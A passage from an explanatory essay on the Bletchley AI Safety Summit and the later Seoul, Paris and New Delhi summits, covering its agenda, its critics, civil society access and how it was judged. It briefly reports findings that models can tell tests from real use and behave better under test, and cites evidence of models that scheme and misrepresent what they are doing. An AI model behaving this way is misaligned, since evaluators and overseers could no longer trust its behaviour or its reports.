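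Bengio's group kept to the schedule. An interim version appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, titled International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The 2025 edition has a wider scope than the summit had. Besides misuse and malfunction, it covers "systemic" risks such as disruption to jobs, loss of privacy and the concentration of the industry in a few companies.

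The 2026 edition found that reliable pre-deployment testing had become harder, partly because models could more often distinguish tests from real use. This bears directly on the testing agreement, because a government can receive a model in time to test it and still misjudge it if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. No country has to act on such a finding. The report has given governments a common body of evidence, as intended, but the politics of the later summits moved in a different direction.

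### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Sunak announced that South Korea and France would both host summits in 2024. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted that each host could set an agenda that suited its own AI goals, as Britain had.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the first follow-up summit in May 2024, and added innovation and inclusion to safety as official themes. Google, OpenAI and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary but more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. They included the reporting pledge that parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking. Booth noted in TIME that xAI had not published a safety report for its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025.

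The French summit was delayed until February 2025. Its hosts called it the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment, public benefit and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. China, whose invitation to Bletchley Sunak had defended fifteen months earlier, signed the statement.

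India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It focused on spreading AI's benefits, particularly to poorer countries. More than 80 countries backed the final declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain, but its initiatives were again voluntary.

Some British politicians now want to return the focus to AI safety and seek a firmer agreement. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

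## Was the summit's scope right, and was it judged a success?

### The choice of risks

Kamala Harris praised Sunak for convening the summit but disagreed with him about what it should cover. In a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she went to Bletchley, she agreed that AI-enabled cyber-attacks and bioweapons were profound threats that demanded global action (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She then described harms that were already happening, including an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each of these was not "existential" for the person concerned, and said that AI safety had to address the "full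 spectrum of AI risk".

The play on "existential" is the weakest part of her argument, because a court can release the father and award him compensation, whereas extinction is irreversible. But her case doesn't depend on the word. The harms she described had real victims and often known remedies, while Sunak himself had counted loss of control among the "most unlikely" dangers. The British government's definition of AI safety also included harms of every kind.

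Harris also disagreed with Sunak about the remedy. She called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step and wanted legislation, because without strong oversight "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over the public. At Bletchley the next day, in *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle*, Harris (2023) told reporters that part of the American role had been to "require" some appreciation of the full range of risks, and that disinformation was one of the biggest concerns for most leaders.

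The organisers answered that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation, and that the summit should not duplicate their efforts. There is also a practical argument for limiting the scope, since two days is very little time and a meeting about every harm from AI might have made progress on none. But the summit was not the only forum dealing with frontier AI. On 30 October the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems, according to an AFP report in the Malay Mail.

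UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023), a column published two weeks later, defended the focus on frontier risks more directly. It argued that "we should take them at their word" when people like Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton warn of danger, and compared them to hypothetical tobacco executives who had been as open about smoking. The comparison is limited because AI executives were warning about a product they were still racing to improve.

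The delegates discussed more than the official scope covered. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries of eight roundtables from the first day, four of them about risks. Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute chaired one of those four, which was entirely about harm to society. In her summary, she calls the risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", using "existential" in the same sense as Harris had.

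The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, was more cautious. According to its summary, current models posed no existential risk and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight, but there was not enough evidence to rule out such a threat from future models. The strongest warnings in the summaries were therefore about society and democracy, the subjects critics had accused the summit of neglecting.

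These summaries are short lists of points that don't record who disagreed or how strongly, but they make it hard to argue that the summit ignored present harms. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, told Perrigo that the scope seemed to have shifted late in the process to include nearer-term risks, which she welcomed.

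The official documents partly support her. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme*, written before the delegates met, lists election disruption, bias and global inequality under Schaake's session. But the government's introduction to the summit, updated on 31 October, still left misinformation and bias outside the main focus. If the scope did widen, it did so while officials were planning the sessions, and they never updated the official description to match.

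Later developments have supported the narrow agenda's attention to misuse. The roundtable chaired by Canada's François-Philippe Champagne concluded that models like GPT-4 made attacks only "slightly easier" for unskilled people, but that the risk would grow. By 2026 the British institute was testing models that could complete whole simulated cyber-attacks on their own.

### Industry and the missing voices

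Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak calling the event "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* on behalf of Connected by Data, a British campaign that had coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

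They objected to a "closed door event" preoccupied with speculation about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The harms they listed included workers fired by algorithm, people unfairly profiled for loans, predictive policing, and artists losing their livelihoods. They wanted the communities most exposed to such harms to have an equal say. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

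The complaints about the summit's subject and its guest list are the same complaint. Unions know a lot about software that hires and fires people but little about bioweapons, so a summit on bioweapons has less reason to invite them. But unions would never have chosen that agenda, and the government settled it without asking them.

Universities, research bodies and campaign groups slightly outnumbered companies and industry bodies on the official guest list, so the charge that Big Tech dominated the summit is not quite right by numbers alone. Vidushi Marda's criticism is harder to answer, because she was a delegate. Marda, who worked for the nonprofit REAL ML and was based in Bangalore, asked Perrigo why civil society at a supposedly global event was mostly American and British. She also said that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

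Kak went further and told Perrigo there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", which the summit in many ways reflected. She feared that if companies set the tone, any regulation that followed would protect their position. Peta Masters, a computer scientist at King's College London, suspected a similar motive behind developers' warnings about AI. In the university's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), she argued that leading developers benefit from exaggerating the power and danger of their products because it makes them seem like the only people able to deal with the problem.

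The summit's results fit a simpler version of Kak's fear. Bletchley produced no regulation for anyone to hide behind, but the companies left with no binding duties and kept control over what outside testers could see. On the eve of the summit, at a reception in Google DeepMind's headquarters, Michelle Donelan told technology leaders that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. A minister would be unlikely to say that to the chemical industry on the eve of a chemical safety summit.

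Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objected to the use of Bletchley Park as the venue. She told Perrigo that successive governments had used the mythology of the codebreakers to justify surveillance, and that Sunak's government was now stretching it to get close to powerful American AI companies. Perrigo added that the wartime agency became GCHQ, which later took part in mass surveillance with the American National Security Agency. None of this affects whether the testing agreement was any good, but it makes the agenda's neglect of misuse by governments more awkward.

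The organisers said they had limited the meeting to around 100 people to keep the discussion small and focused. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, also blamed the size of the venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. That is a weak excuse, because the government had picked Bletchley for its symbolism. About 150 representatives came, by the UK government's count, so the venue had room for more than 100.

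Officials had also tried to consult more widely before the summit, holding four official events with partners including the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute and taking questions from the public on social media. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* states that the views gathered "helped shape" the discussions. That may be true, but being consulted did not guarantee a place at the summit.

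Some civil society attendees valued being there. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with 105 partner organisations, chaired a roundtable on what national governments should do. In Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, she praised the "remarkable civil society contingent" and the presence of governments that rarely attend such meetings, but wrote that events like this remind her "of who is not in the room". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, reported that Carnegie and other selected civil society groups had joined the closing session with Sunak, Harris and the companies' chief executives. That was real access, though Carnegie is not the sort of organisation the letter's signatories had in mind.

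People left out of the summit had the AI Fringe, a separate series of events in London and around the country that covered the subjects the government had set aside. It let critics air their views publicly but gave them no part in the negotiations. Finlay hoped the Fringe would become a tradition. Mercedes Bunz, also of King's, thought it had succeeded in putting Google DeepMind on the same programme as small groups such as the Public Law Project, which monitors the government's use of AI.

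### Pausing, and laying groundwork

The protesters at the gate, from a group called Pause AI, wanted much more than a declaration. They wanted a temporary halt to training any model more powerful than GPT-4. One protester, Gideon Futerman, told Perrigo that polls increasingly showed public support for slowing AI down and that a pause was both necessary and achievable.

Mustafa Suleyman told the press inside the summit that he disagreed with pausing the next generation of models, but he would not rule out a later pause. He expected the industry to have to consider the question "very seriously" within about five years, or by late 2028. He saw no catastrophic danger in models of GPT-4's size, so someone would have to notice in time when that changed, and in 2023 only the companies were well placed to do so.

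Summit participants had also discussed a pause. According to the summary of Teo's roundtable, it may be suitable to restrict some frontier development, or "potentially even" pause it, while safety research continues, but this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting round the rules. Many in the industry had dismissed the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter as unenforceable for the same reason.

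Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, told Perrigo that Britain had done "something really phenomenal", though he is one of the more outspoken people on existential risk and might have been expected to side with the protesters. He did not think such meetings produced policy, and called Bletchley "the kind of place where the groundwork gets laid". Some delegates hoped that an international framework would eventually be able to enforce a decision to pause.

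The summit's groundwork is only valuable if people build on it. Donelan's roundtable concluded that the companies' safety policies needed to improve in "months, not years" and did not replace the need for governments to regulate. Participants also proposed more ambitious policies and agreed to revisit them at the summits in South Korea and France. France had other priorities by the time it hosted its summit, and the British Parliament has still not passed a law on frontier AI.

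### Open models

The delegates disagreed more about whether companies should release powerful models openly. Opponents feared that anyone who downloaded a model could misuse it. Supporters thought that a monopoly held by a few profit-driven companies was the greater danger, and that outside researchers could make open models safer.

*Nations pledge to work together to contain ‘catastrophic’ risks of artificial intelligence* (Chan and Lawless, 2023), an Associated Press report from the first day, noted that open systems let researchers find and deal with faults quickly. But Yoshua Bengio stressed that once a developer has released such a system, "anybody can use it and tune it for malicious purposes". Suleyman told the same reporters that the formal sessions saw significant disagreements over open source and between countries of the global north and south.

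The roundtable chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences came closest to Bengio's position. Its summary says that open models help research and transparency, but that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release. China's vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had been less cautious in his speech, which defended open release. The scientists' roundtable, chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, advised delegates to discuss the matter "but not too heatedly".

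Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought the summit had given participants too little time to find much common ground. In her sessions there was "quite a bit of agreement" that a simple choice between open and closed models was too crude, but people still disagreed about what should replace it. In practice, that leaves each developer to decide how openly to release its models. The dispute matters more now than in 2023 because the best open models are only months behind the closed ones.

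### Verdicts in November 2023

Most of the early verdicts were favourable, but they used different standards. Perrigo's article, headlined "limited, but meaningful, progress", judged the summit by how concrete its results were. He noted that officials had not tried to agree on enforceable limits and that Sunak's main announcement was short on detail. Chan and Lawless were similarly measured, treating the number of countries that signed the declaration as an achievement even though it was "light on details" and proposed no way to regulate AI.

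In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, called the summit a success on its own narrow terms. He placed its announcements at the "upper end of plausible outcomes", judged against what had seemed likely two weeks earlier. He was less impressed by Sunak's deference in the interview with Elon Musk. He also thought other countries had "humoured" Britain's hopes of leadership as much as embraced them, and that Britain's influence over AI might already have peaked.

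Gill's standard was low, partly because the government had lowered it. In June, Sunak had wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. AFP reported that by late October his government had scaled back ideas such as a new regulatory body because other countries showed little enthusiasm. A non-binding declaration and a British testing institute look much more modest than what he had hoped for in June.

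Cuéllar (2023) was the most enthusiastic, calling the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*. He thought the relationships formed there mattered about as much as the commitments. Many of the digital ministers, diplomats and executives were meeting for the first time. He also reported sharp disagreements, including over how much attention to give bias, disinformation and jobs.

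Cuéllar's judgement needs some discounting, partly because he had contributed to the work he was assessing. He chaired one of the roundtables, and he wrote openly that Carnegie staff had worked with the British government on the summit and had argued for the scientific panel, the institute and pre-deployment testing. He also wrote that China had signed the commitment on pre-deployment testing, which would have been a breakthrough, but China had signed only the Bletchley Declaration.

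The King's College researchers disagreed about the summit. Raquel Iniesta, a statistician, thought it "beat expectations" for a first summit, and praised the scientific panel and the agreement on the need for testing. Juan Grigera, who studies international development, repeated the open letter's judgement that it was a missed opportunity. Steven Jiawei Hai credited the summit with a global consensus but wanted more developing countries and smaller companies involved.

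Bunz focused her criticism on Britain. She thought the declaration reminded companies of their responsibility without giving them a framework to follow, and that the government was leaving businesses to do work it should have done itself. She expected other countries' rules to apply in Britain by default if it wrote none of its own. She was struck that Sunak thought AI was too poorly understood to regulate when the police were already using facial recognition on the public.

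The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* was among the favourable reviews, saying that "for all the carping" the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety. These reviews mostly considered whether Bletchley was a good start, while Grigera and the open letter's signatories asked who it was for, so a successful declaration could not have changed their answer.

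### Later assessments

The Paris summit of February 2025 made Bletchley look better to people worried about catastrophic risks. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2025) contrasted the vague Paris statement with the "specific commitments" on testing that companies had made at Bletchley and Seoul. That description is generous, because the Bletchley agreement did not oblige any company to hand over a model. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, said the Paris meeting was supposed to continue Bletchley's work but had turned to "boosterism".

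Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger who writes about AI, was angrier. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, he called the earlier summits "perhaps the most promising thing happening" in international coordination on AI safety, though he dismissed the Bletchley Declaration as diplomatic boilerplate. After the Paris summit, he concluded that the dream "seems to be dead". He expected the earlier summits' concrete legacy to be the safety frameworks that the major Western developers had published, which describe how they will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to any they find.

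Mowshowitz did not think those frameworks were enough. He thought voluntary commitments can work if there are only a few companies, they are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and governments would step in if things went wrong. In his view, only the first condition was more or less met in early 2025.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* welcomed the end of a focus on "far-fetched risks". It agrees with Mowshowitz about what happened between Bletchley and Paris, but disagrees with him about whether the risks were real enough to deserve a summit.

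After the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the complaint about industry still applied, although the complaint about narrowness was out of date. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, written for the Brookings Institution, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) argued that societal impact had never been central to any of the summits, including Bletchley. The New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants, yet organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended.

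The British think tank Chatham House reached nearly the opposite conclusion about size in *Do AI summits work?* (2026). It gave each summit some credit for progress but found the non-binding results inadequate as the technology accelerated. It blamed overcrowding for the lack of progress at New Delhi, where safety competed with promises to spread AI faster, and recommended smaller expert or regional meetings. Bletchley's organisers had originally made a similar case for inviting 100 people. However, Chatham House also warned that small meetings can reproduce existing inequalities of power.

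These later assessments made one of Bletchley's results look less valuable, though they did not find that the summit had achieved less than people thought at the time. Gill had counted the promise of further summits among the concrete gains, and delegates had postponed their more ambitious ideas until those meetings. The meetings took place, but the agenda moved to investment, adoption and development.

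Cuéllar, who attended all four summits, still defends the process. In the podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he responded to the charge that nobody enforces the summits' declarations by saying that progress on smallpox and nuclear weapons had also looked slow and messy from the inside. He pointed to the network of safety institutes as a real if incomplete achievement, and called the change of direction in Paris predictable and reasonable. But he now describes some of the companies' commitments as too general, because they left open which tests a company would run, how far outsiders would be involved and what it would report. He also thinks governments and companies still don't take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough, and cites early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent what they are doing.
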